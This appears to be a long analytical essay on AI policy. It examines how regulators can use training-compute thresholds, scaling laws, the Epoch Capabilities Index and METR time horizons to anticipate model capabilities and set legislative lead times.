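training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the weights in the network, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training data. For every token, making a prediction takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more per weight.

The full-size GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, according to *Compounding Intelligence* (Qureshi, 2024). At about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, its training took about 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. The largest of Meta's Llama 3 models had 405 billion parameters, according to *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* (tmychow). Training it on about 15 trillion tokens took about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than a hundred times as much.

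Outsiders who use the rule can get badly wrong estimates. Qureshi's rough figures for GPT-4 are 1.75 trillion parameters and 13 trillion tokens, which would give 1.4 × 10^26 operations. But he also says that no publicly known model had passed 10^26 by then. The likely explanation is that many large models use only some of their weights for each token, in which case only those weights should be counted. OpenAI has not published the numbers needed to check this.

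A regulator can also estimate training compute from the hardware. Suppose a cluster has 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second, and training keeps them 40% busy. The cluster would perform 4 × 10^19 useful operations a second, reaching a total of 10^25 in about three days and 10^26 in about a month. An inspector who knows what hardware is in a building can use the same calculation to work out which training runs are possible there.

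Both figures in the example come from current law. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also place a model in this class based on its capabilities, regardless of its training compute.

California's SB 53, adopted in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their developers must publish a report on each new model before releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. President Biden's 2023 executive order had already required developers to notify the federal government about models above the same threshold, and set a threshold of 10^23 for models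 trained mainly on biological sequences.

The 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds are both round numbers, and the tenfold gap between them suggests that no one knows precisely where to set a threshold. By the estimates above, the largest Llama 3 model falls between the two.

### A better model from less compute

Compute thresholds only make sense if compute helps predict what a model can do. In 2024 Qureshi wrote that the growth of compute made AI's future abilities unusually easy to estimate, but there were already exceptions. He noted that users preferred GPT-4 to Google's Gemini Ultra, which was reportedly close to the 10^26 threshold, and concluded that scale is not the only thing that matters.

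GPT-5 was a much bigger exception. Each earlier generation of OpenAI's models had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue that pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) instead estimates that GPT-5 used less than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, while doing better on many useful tasks such as coding. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and Epoch AI calls the exact numbers uncertain.

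This happened because training methods changed. Until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make much better use of post-training, mainly through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Epoch AI estimates that this cut the pre-training compute needed for a given level of performance to roughly a tenth. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training can match the result with $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. The estimate is based on limited data and varies with the test used to measure performance.

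Pre-training still worked, however. tmychow fitted a trend to Meta's eight Llama 3 models and found that GPT-4.5, with ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, did about as well as the trend predicted or better. Compute was still a decent guide to ability among models made in the same way, but it failed when a developer changed the method, which is when a regulator would most want a warning.

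Epoch AI expects the relationship to recover somewhat. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at a hundredth of pre-training compute, it would catch up in eight months, and further growth would then require much larger total budgets. Epoch AI therefore thought that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. A forecast of what one company will choose to do is much less reliable than a forecast of how many chips it will own.

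Chip ownership was already an unreliable guide to how much compute went into training a model. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. The very largest training runs grew about fivefold a year over roughly the same period, which would amount to more than fiftyfold growth in two and a half years, but they did not always produce the best models. Much of the hardware was used for other work. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, rather than to final training runs or to serving customers.

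Computing after training also matters more. According to the IEA, a model that reasons at length or works as an agent can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as one that writes a short text. Meanwhile, the energy needed for a given task has been falling at least tenfold a year. AI data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025, which would have meant fifteen times as many tasks if the mix of tasks had stayed the same. Because the mix changed, electricity use is a poor measure of how much work AI is doing and an even worse measure of how difficult that work is.

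Then there are algorithmic improvements, which let developers reach the same performance with less compute. Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that the compute required had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Their 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 14 months. For a threshold that has to last three years, the width of that range matters more than the middle of it:

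| Compute halves every | Reduction over 3 years | Compute to match a model that first took 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 8 months | 23 times | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| 5 months | 147 times | 6.8 × 10^23 |

At the slow end, the EU's threshold still catches the later model. At the central estimate it already misses it.

### What regulators lose

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that while pre-training was the main source of progress, regulators could find out who was building the next big model by tracking a few scarce resources. Scaling laws gave them a rough idea of how good the model would be. Only a handful of rich companies could afford to compete, so the rules could apply only to them. Caputo thinks all of this is at risk if progress comes from sources other than pre-training.

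His main worry is that the leading developers will get stuck at what he calls the pretraining frontier, the highest level of ability reachable by scaling up pre-training alone. Others would then catch up, demand for the best training chips would fall, the chips would become cheaper, and researchers would leave to start their own companies. Regulators would have many more developers to watch, each trying something different, with no simple measure of which ones matter. Export controls on chips would also become much less effective.

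So far, the first half of this argument has held up better than the second. GPT-5 is a clear case of a more useful model that a regulator would have underrated if they had judged it by its training run. But chips have not become plentiful. The IEA expects the shortage of high-end memory to last until at least the end of 2027, and four companies are spending more than $700 billion in a year. Caputo allowed for this. He thought developers would look for new ways to turn compute into progress, because scale favours companies that already have it. The possibilities he named were longer computation per answer, synthetic data and automated research.

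He may also be too hard on the EU's threshold. He says that its wording, which refers to the cumulative compute used for training, would have to be stretched a lot to cover reasoning models. But a recital in the Act's preamble already includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, and SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI raises a harder problem, which is whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a large model that wrote its training data. Neither law counts the compute a model uses once customers have it.

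Caputo suggests counting all compute, including use after release, and having cloud companies report unusually heavy use to the regulator. This would close the gap, but the regulator would have to know what cloud customers are doing. He accepts that the approach might still fail if dangerous uses need no more compute than harmless ones.

### A cheap first filter

There is still a good case for using compute thresholds only to decide which models get a closer look. A developer has to know its compute budget before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. Counting operations also takes less work than testing for dangerous abilities, and a threshold spares university groups and small firms whose models are far below it. If a harmless model is included, the result is some paperwork and testing. In the EU, crossing the threshold creates a presumption that the provider can contest,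 and the Commission can change the number.

It will need to use that power, because a fixed threshold becomes outdated in two ways. More companies will cross 10^25 as chips improve, with models that are no longer remarkable, and better methods will let some models below it do what only the largest could do before. Raising the threshold would exclude more of the unremarkable models, but also more of the capable smaller ones. A compute threshold therefore needs to be paired with another way to cover small but capable models, which the EU has and a law based on compute alone would lack.

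Legislators can also base thresholds on companies instead of models. Illinois' SB 315 uses company size or revenue, and SB 53 uses revenue for its heavier duties. Revenue appears in audited accounts and doesn't depend on how anyone trains a model, so the rule still works when training methods change. With a revenue threshold, the expensive duties also fall on companies that can afford them.

The revenue test's weakness is that it measures past sales. A new company with several billion dollars from investors could train a frontier model before it has sold anything, and a developer that gives away an open-weight model may earn little from it. I think SB 53's combination of compute and revenue tests is better than either alone for deciding which developers should do the most work. But revenue counts only if a developer has passed the compute threshold, so a developer whose models are efficient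 enough to stay below 10^26 operations is not covered, however high its revenue.

### Planning from inputs

Inputs are a good basis for decisions about physical infrastructure. A grid operator that must choose a transmission line now for the 2030s can use the IEA's range, as long as it waits for signs of construction before committing to a particular site. A regulator can register large clusters while they are being built and hire enough inspectors for them. It can also be reasonably sure that nobody will start and finish a much larger cluster within a year, because getting the electrical transformers alone takes two years.

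A government can't use the same figures to work out what the next model will be able to do. A new cluster might train one enormous model, run thousands of experiments or answer customers' questions, and its owner can change the mix without building anything. Uncertainty about efficiency gains is a further problem for any rule with a long lead time. The IEA's two forecasts for 2030 differ by about 5%, while the two ends of Ho and colleagues' range for efficiency differ by a factor of 25 after three years. A threshold written into law today could be about right by then or almost useless, and the legislature can't tell which from the number of data centres being built.

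## Average performance: scaling laws and trend lines

If a government can't predict how capable the next model will be from chip counts, it can try to extrapolate from the capability of past models. Researchers have plotted the average performance of AI models for years, and the trend lines nearly always go up. Planning around these lines assumes that they are smooth enough to extend. That assumption has held up very well for the direction of progress but much less well for its speed. Published estimates of how quickly models improve differ by about a factor of two, which compounds to a factor of more than twenty after two years.

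### The scaling law for loss

Loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, follows the most regular trend line. The model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, an average loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 13.5%.

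The usual formula gives the loss L of a model with N parameters after training on D tokens:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict with certainty how a sentence will continue. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model being too small, and B/D^b is the extra loss from too little training text. As *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) explains, researchers find the five constants by training many models and fitting the formula to the results. If a is 0.3, for example, ten times as many parameters will halve A/N^a, and halving it again takes another factor of ten.

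Researchers have already revised the scaling law once. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) used simpler formulas with no E. Its exponent for compute was about 0.05, according to *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), so ten times the compute cuts loss by about 11%. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues tested larger scales with better training settings and found that parameters and data should grow almost equally, according to *Scaling Law for Language Models Training Considering Batch Size* (2024). GPT-3 had trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, while the largest Llama 3 model trained on about 37. Both teams found smooth curves, but the first team drew poor advice from its curve about what developers should build next.

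The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a famous successful forecast. OpenAI fitted a similar curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Soon after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the curve to predict the model's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data, and the prediction was very accurate. It also predicted GPT-4's success on a set of short programming problems, using runs with at most a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI published the forecasts along with the results, so outsiders have to trust that it didn't leave out any failures.

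Developers can use a good loss forecast to judge whether an expensive training run is likely to work, but legislatures can learn very little from it. Loss is an average over every token, including punctuation, and most tokens have no bearing on whether a model can repair a program or plan a fraud. No table converts a loss of 1.78 into a list of jobs the model can do. Post-training then changes what the model does, and its aim is no longer to lower loss on ordinary text.

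### Reinforcement learning is harder to extrapolate

As more of the gains come from reinforcement learning, a forecaster needs to know whether that follows a curve too. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that it does, but the curve is S-shaped. In slightly simplified notation, the share of problems a model solves after training with compute C is

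R(C) = R_0 + (R_max − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^k)

R_0 is the score at the start, R_max is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and k sets how steep the curve is. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to scores on 1,000 problems held out of training, with 16 attempts at each. They excluded roughly the first 1,500 chip-hours from the fit because the results were more stable without them. The held-out problems were of the same kind as the training problems, so a good fit doesn't show that the gains carry over to other kinds of problems.

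Researchers often can't observe the S-curve's ceiling, because it appears only late in training, at a scale few can afford. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore compares the S-curve with a simpler law in which the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Both fitted the data almost perfectly.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose a model started at 20%, its ceiling is 80%, k is 1, and it has now reached 50%. With twice the compute, the S-curve and a straight line with the same slope at 50% both give 60%. With ten times the compute, the S-curve gives 75% and the straight line gives 85%. With a hundred times, the S-curve gives 79% and the straight line gives 119%, which is impossible.

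In the experiments, extrapolation was highly reliable up to twice the compute for mathematics, and less so for coding and planning. This is a much smaller range than the ten-thousandfold increase in compute over which OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss. If post-training compute can grow tenfold every four months, as an estimate cited by Epoch AI suggests, it doubles in about five weeks. The leading companies may have better private forecasts, but regulators can't plan around them without seeing them.

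### One scale from 41 tests

Test scores measure what a government wants to know more directly than loss does, but models soon become too capable for any single test to measure. Epoch AI therefore combines results from 41 standard tests, called benchmarks, on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

Epoch AI borrowed the method from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different papers. It collects the scores of many models on many benchmarks, with plenty of gaps, since few models have taken every test. It then assumes that each model has a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and that

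expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where s is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer looks for the values of C, D and s that best fit all the results together. If the same models do well on one test and badly on another, the second must be harder, and so a new model that took only the hard test can be compared with an old one that took only the easy test. Finally, Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released by Anthropic in 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

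Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 167 points in September 2026, and estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The rise has been steady, but *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimated that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. A forecast made in early 2024 by extending the existing trend would have correctly predicted that scores would rise, but at only about half the actual rate.

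A point on the ECI also doesn't represent a fixed amount of capability, because its size depends on the modelling assumptions. *General capability*, a forum post, compares the index with IQ, where the gap between 115 and 130 need not be the same amount of intelligence as the gap between 85 and 100. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that some tests are trivial for people and hard for AI, so a single scale of difficulty can't be right for both. A high average can also hide a weakness that users notice at once. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the newsletter writer Zvi reports that OpenAI's new model solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted.

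### Measuring ability in hours

METR, a nonprofit, uses a unit that is easier to understand. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than the model's own working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's.

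METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It has the model attempt each task six times and checks for cheating. Then it fits a curve for the probability p that the model completes a task that takes people time t:

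p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

When the task length t equals h, the probability of success p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The constant k sets how fast p falls as tasks get longer.

The first four rows below come from the table METR (2026) published in January. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
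|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. METR can measure a model's horizon only if its test suite has enough tasks that the model fails, and few of those were left. The suite had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or longer. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. Lee reports that David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely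 noisy".

The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low standard. On METR's older set of tasks, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those figures imply that k is about 0.58, which puts the curve's 95% horizon at about two minutes. METR responds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. That is useful for tracking the trend, but not for deciding whether to let a model work unsupervised for an afternoon.

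### Doubling times

METR originally estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, 131 days for models since 2023 (with an interval of 107 to 161) and 89 days for models since 2024. The estimate therefore varies more than twofold depending on which years METR includes.

The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89, although the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the new suite is better but probably measures a slightly different trend.

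In an outside analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times, including the times for tasks that some or all of the people had failed. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the normal difference between two people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that remains untested.

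Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them half an hour, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. The time horizons of leading models passed through the two-to-thirty-minute range in 2024 and early 2025, so some of their rapid growth since 2024 may come from the way METR measures difficulty.

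### Tidy tasks and real work

Unlike most work, METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a score that a computer can check. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are so contrived, and the sample of human testers so small and biased, that the graph shows almost nothing of substance. He is right about the tasks, and METR accepts that they are much cleaner than real work. But his conclusion goes too far, because the doubling times change little even when the human data changes a lot.

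There is now some evidence from real work, although it comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents completed its researchers' tasks without help:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents still failed slightly more than half of 2–4 hour tasks, whereas METR had estimated Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more in the spring. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses a stricter standard of 80% success. He calculates that agents meet it on real tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while extrapolations from the benchmarks predict tasks 33 to 41 times as long. He concludes that progress on real work is also far slower than the famous charts suggest.

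The evidence for Naam's first conclusion, about the level, is strong, but his second, about slow growth, is less secure. In October, agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they did in March on tasks half as long. At those success rates, the length of tasks agents could handle more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's original trend. Naam found slow growth at the 80% success rate, where agents may well be improving more slowly.

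METR addressed part of this problem in its 20 November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which adds far longer tasks and some open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker when a task needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Average performance on checkable tasks can therefore stay on trend while performance on other kinds of work falls behind.

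### Two years from 320 minutes

The lead-time test from the first section requires a starting value and a growth rate. Here the starting value is Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes, and the growth rate is one of three doubling times: METR's slowest, its fastest, and the four months that METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gave as a possible rate for 2024.

| Time from start | Doubling every 196 days | Every 4 months | Every 89 days | Fastest ÷ slowest |
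|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10 hours | 15 hours | 22 hours | 2.2 |
| 12 months | 19 hours | 43 hours | 92 hours | 4.7 |
| 24 months | 70 hours | 340 hours | 1,600 hours | 22 |

This calculation is not a forecast. In working time, 70 hours is just under two weeks, 340 hours is about two months and 1,600 hours is most of a year. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered its values for recent models by up to 20%, so the true starting point is probably below 320 minutes.

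The correction has little effect here. A starting value 20% too high makes every date in the calculation one to two months too early. An error of a factor of 2.3 would move the dates by four to eight months. Errors in the growth rate are worse because they compound. If the doubling time were 80 days instead of 89, the two-year figure would almost double.

Suppose a legislature wants to require developers to hold a licence once models can do a month of skilled work, about 160 hours, with 50% success. Models would reach that level after 14 months on the fastest path, 20 on the middle one and 32 on the slowest. On all three paths, a rule that takes effect within a year would be too early, while a licence would be justified after three years. Many statutes take between about 14 and 32 months, and over that range, whether models will have reached the threshold depends on which rate is right.

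The rates differ mainly because they cover different years, so measuring old models more carefully won't settle which one to use. The slow rate includes the period before 2024, when developers built models differently. The fast rate may reflect a burst of progress in reinforcement learning that can't last. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute. However, METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

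People who follow these numbers closely get the pace wrong too. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published her predictions for 2026 on 14 January. About a month later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence) that her software engineering forecasts already looked much too conservative.

All three paths also assume that growth stays exponential. METR chose an exponential because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity by a fixed date. It rejects S-shaped curves because it has seen no sign of slowing, and without one, tiny differences in the data could put the estimated ceiling almost anywhere. This is a sensible reason not to fit an S-shaped curve, but it does not rule out a ceiling.

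### When the test runs out

A trend in benchmark scores is usable only while the scores still differ between stronger and weaker models. Once the best models get nearly everything right, the benchmark is saturated, and scores level off even if the models keep improving.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best score was about 5%. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version with 43 problems, after an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems across all of FrontierMath. By September GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the new version and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated 14 months after its launch, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

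Much of that time was of little use for forecasting. At 5% a model has solved two or three problems out of 50, so one lucky answer changes the score a lot. Near the top, a few errors in the answer key affect the score more than real progress does. On a curve like those behind the ECI, going from 98% to 99% takes about 18 times as much extra capability as going from 50% to 51%. Only scores in the middle of the range measure capability well, and AI passed through that range in about a year. If a legislature had decided in July 2025 that a 50% score on Tier 4 would trigger some duty, and the law had taken 18 months to come into force, models would have passed 50% before the duty took effect.

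The usual remedy is a harder test, but scores on the new test don't continue the old trend line. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* pointed out in 2025 that nobody could forecast benchmark scores for the AI of 2027, because nobody had yet built tests hard enough to challenge it. The ECI and the time horizon were meant to solve this by putting old and new tests on one scale. They help, but they too need a constant supply of hard new tasks, and the drop from 109 to 89 days shows that new tasks can change the trend.

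### Preparing without a date

Governments have good reason to prepare now for much more capable models. Even on the slowest path, the horizon grows thirteenfold in two years, and the wide gap between benchmarks and real work influences when the effects arrive more than whether they do. Hiring evaluators, obtaining legal access to companies' test results and drafting rules for more autonomous systems would be worthwhile whether the horizon reaches 70 hours or 1,600.

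A law that says licensing begins on 1 January 2029 assumes a growth rate, and nobody knows that rate well enough to set a date. Legislators could instead write the level of ability into the law, leave the date open, and have a regulator update its estimate of when AI will reach that level every six months. Over six months, the fastest and slowest paths differ by only about a factor of two.

The regulator would then need tests that still work at that level, and those take time to make. METR can run existing tasks on a new model in a week or two. But to time three people on a single 160-hour task, it would have to pay for 480 hours of skilled work, and it would need many such tasks. A regulator that plans to act when models can do a month's work has to commission these tasks before any model can do them, which on the fastest path means by early 2027.

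## Which particular abilities appear, and when

Regulators can use long tasks to gauge how capable models are in general, but many of the harms that worry legislators depend on one particular ability. A model that can break into a power company's network is dangerous even if it is very bad at preparing tax returns. Anyone who writes rules for such a model in advance assumes that people can foresee the ability. People have been fairly good at identifying dangerous abilities early, but bad at predicting when models will gain them. One published method gives between about five months' and a year's notice for tasks that every existing model still fails.

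### Abilities that small models lack

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. Scores stay close to random guessing while training compute grows, sometimes a hundredfold or more, and then rise well above chance. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted the rise.

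Even a model's developers can read too much into a failed test. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word means the same thing in two sentences, and GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers suspected the design of the network and suggested training a different kind of model. But GPT-3 was too small: Google later trained PaLM, which had the same broad design and about eight times the compute, and it scored clearly above chance.

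The amount of training compute at which an ability appears also varies between models. GPT-3 could add and subtract three-digit numbers at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, while Google's LaMDA needed about 10^23. Google found that training models to follow instructions made those with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only much larger ones. Another team soon got the benefit in smaller models of a different design. A legislature therefore can't look up the compute at which a dangerous ability will appear and set its threshold just below that.

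### Twenty steps in a row

Some of these jumps may come from the way researchers score the test. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argue that this explains most of them. Suppose a task has L steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and the examiner gives credit only if every step is right. If the steps are independent, then

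chance of completing the task = p^L

For a task with 20 steps, this gives:

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of wrong steps | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.85 | 3 | 4% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

From 0.80 to 0.95, the model makes one fewer mistake in each row. An examiner who counts mistakes sees steady progress, but one who counts completed tasks sees almost none until the ability seems to appear suddenly. A small test makes the jump look even sharper, because with only 50 tasks, a model at 0.80 would more likely than not complete none.

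Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When they gave credit only for perfect answers, the ability to produce long answers seemed to appear suddenly as models got larger. When they counted the wrong digits in the same answers, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model got more perfect answers than chance would explain. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. Schaeffer suggested to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities in larger models.

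A government cares about the whole task, and success on the whole task can rise sharply even when the success rate per step rises smoothly. An attacker who needs 20 steps to work gains little from 19. If a model goes from completing 1% of attacks to completing 36%, the danger has changed a great deal. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) make the same point about policy in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They also found that two standard tests still showed a jump when they replaced all-or-nothing scoring with the probability the model gave to the right answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

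The smooth curve is useful as an early warning. A regulator who saw the success rate per step rise from 0.80 to 0.85 to 0.90 in successive models could expect 0.95 soon and work out what that would mean for complete tasks. But the regulator would need to know the steps, have a way to score each one, and start measuring while models still failed at nearly every complete task. The measurements would also have to be precise, since a success rate of 0.94 per step gives 29% on the complete task and 0.96 gives 44%. Real steps also aren't independent. An agent that notices a mistake can try again and so succeed more often than the formula predicts, while an early mistake that it misses can ruin every later step.

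For a break-in, a security expert can list the stages. For an ability that nobody has thought of, there are no steps to score.

### Forecasting a score from smaller models

OpenAI used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how well GPT-4 would do on short programming problems. Other researchers have studied how often such forecasts work.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. On 18 of them (39%), scores rose smoothly as the models' loss fell. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped, or showed no clear pattern.

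Small changes in the set-up could also change the pattern. Two teams gave models the same commonsense test but used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences. One team's scores followed a clean curve, while the other's went up and down. The 39% comes from a single study of fairly small models, so it's a poor estimate of how often forecasts would fail for frontier models. But the study does show that a regulator has to check each ability separately, and again after changing the test.

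A year after the mirage paper, Schaeffer and a different group of colleagues explained why results on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict. Suppose a model assigns the right answer a probability of 40%. If it splits the other 60% evenly among three wrong answers, each gets 20% and the model chooses the right answer. If it puts the whole 60% on one wrong answer, it chooses that one. Forecasters therefore have to predict the probability the model will assign to each wrong answer as well as to the right one.

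*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect in five families of models on twelve tests. On a set of hard science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. When the score compared the right answer with the wrong ones, this was true of only about 40% of the questions, and right-or-wrong scoring did worse still. The Brier score, a continuous measure that had made jumps disappear in the 2023 paper, did not fix this, so a smoother score is not necessarily more predictable.

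Both studies had scores that varied between models. The harder case, and the one that matters most for a new danger, is a task on which every existing model is still guessing. Snell and colleagues found a way to get some information out of such models by fine-tuning them, which means training them a little further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models began to beat chance at a weaker general level than ordinary ones, and more examples moved that point earlier. For each amount of fine-tuning data, Snell and colleagues described the score as

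score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

where L is the model's loss from pre-training, B is roughly the score from guessing, and A is how fast the score rises once it starts. E is the loss at which it starts. They fitted a curve to the way E moves as the amount of data shrinks, and extended it to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The result is a prediction of when a model will manage the task without fine-tuning.

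They tested this on OpenLLaMA, an open family of models. Using only versions with 3 billion weights, all of which performed at or very near chance, they predicted when the versions with 7 and 13 billion weights would start to succeed. The last column below converts to time, assuming that the largest training runs grow 4.5-fold a year, in line with the recent rate.

| Test | How much further ahead in compute the forecast worked | Warning time |
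|---|---|---|
| General knowledge exams (MMLU) | 4.3 times | 12 months |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 3.9 times | 11 months |
| Grammar judgements (CoLA) | 2.3 times | 7 months |
| Commonsense questions (CommonsenseQA) | 1.9 times | 5 months |

Snell and colleagues say that this falls "far short" of the thousandfold range of OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast. At the same growth rate, a statute with a lead time of 18 months would need a forecast that holds for models trained with about 9.5 times as much compute. The actual warning time could be shorter than the table suggests, because developers also improve models through better training methods and post-training.

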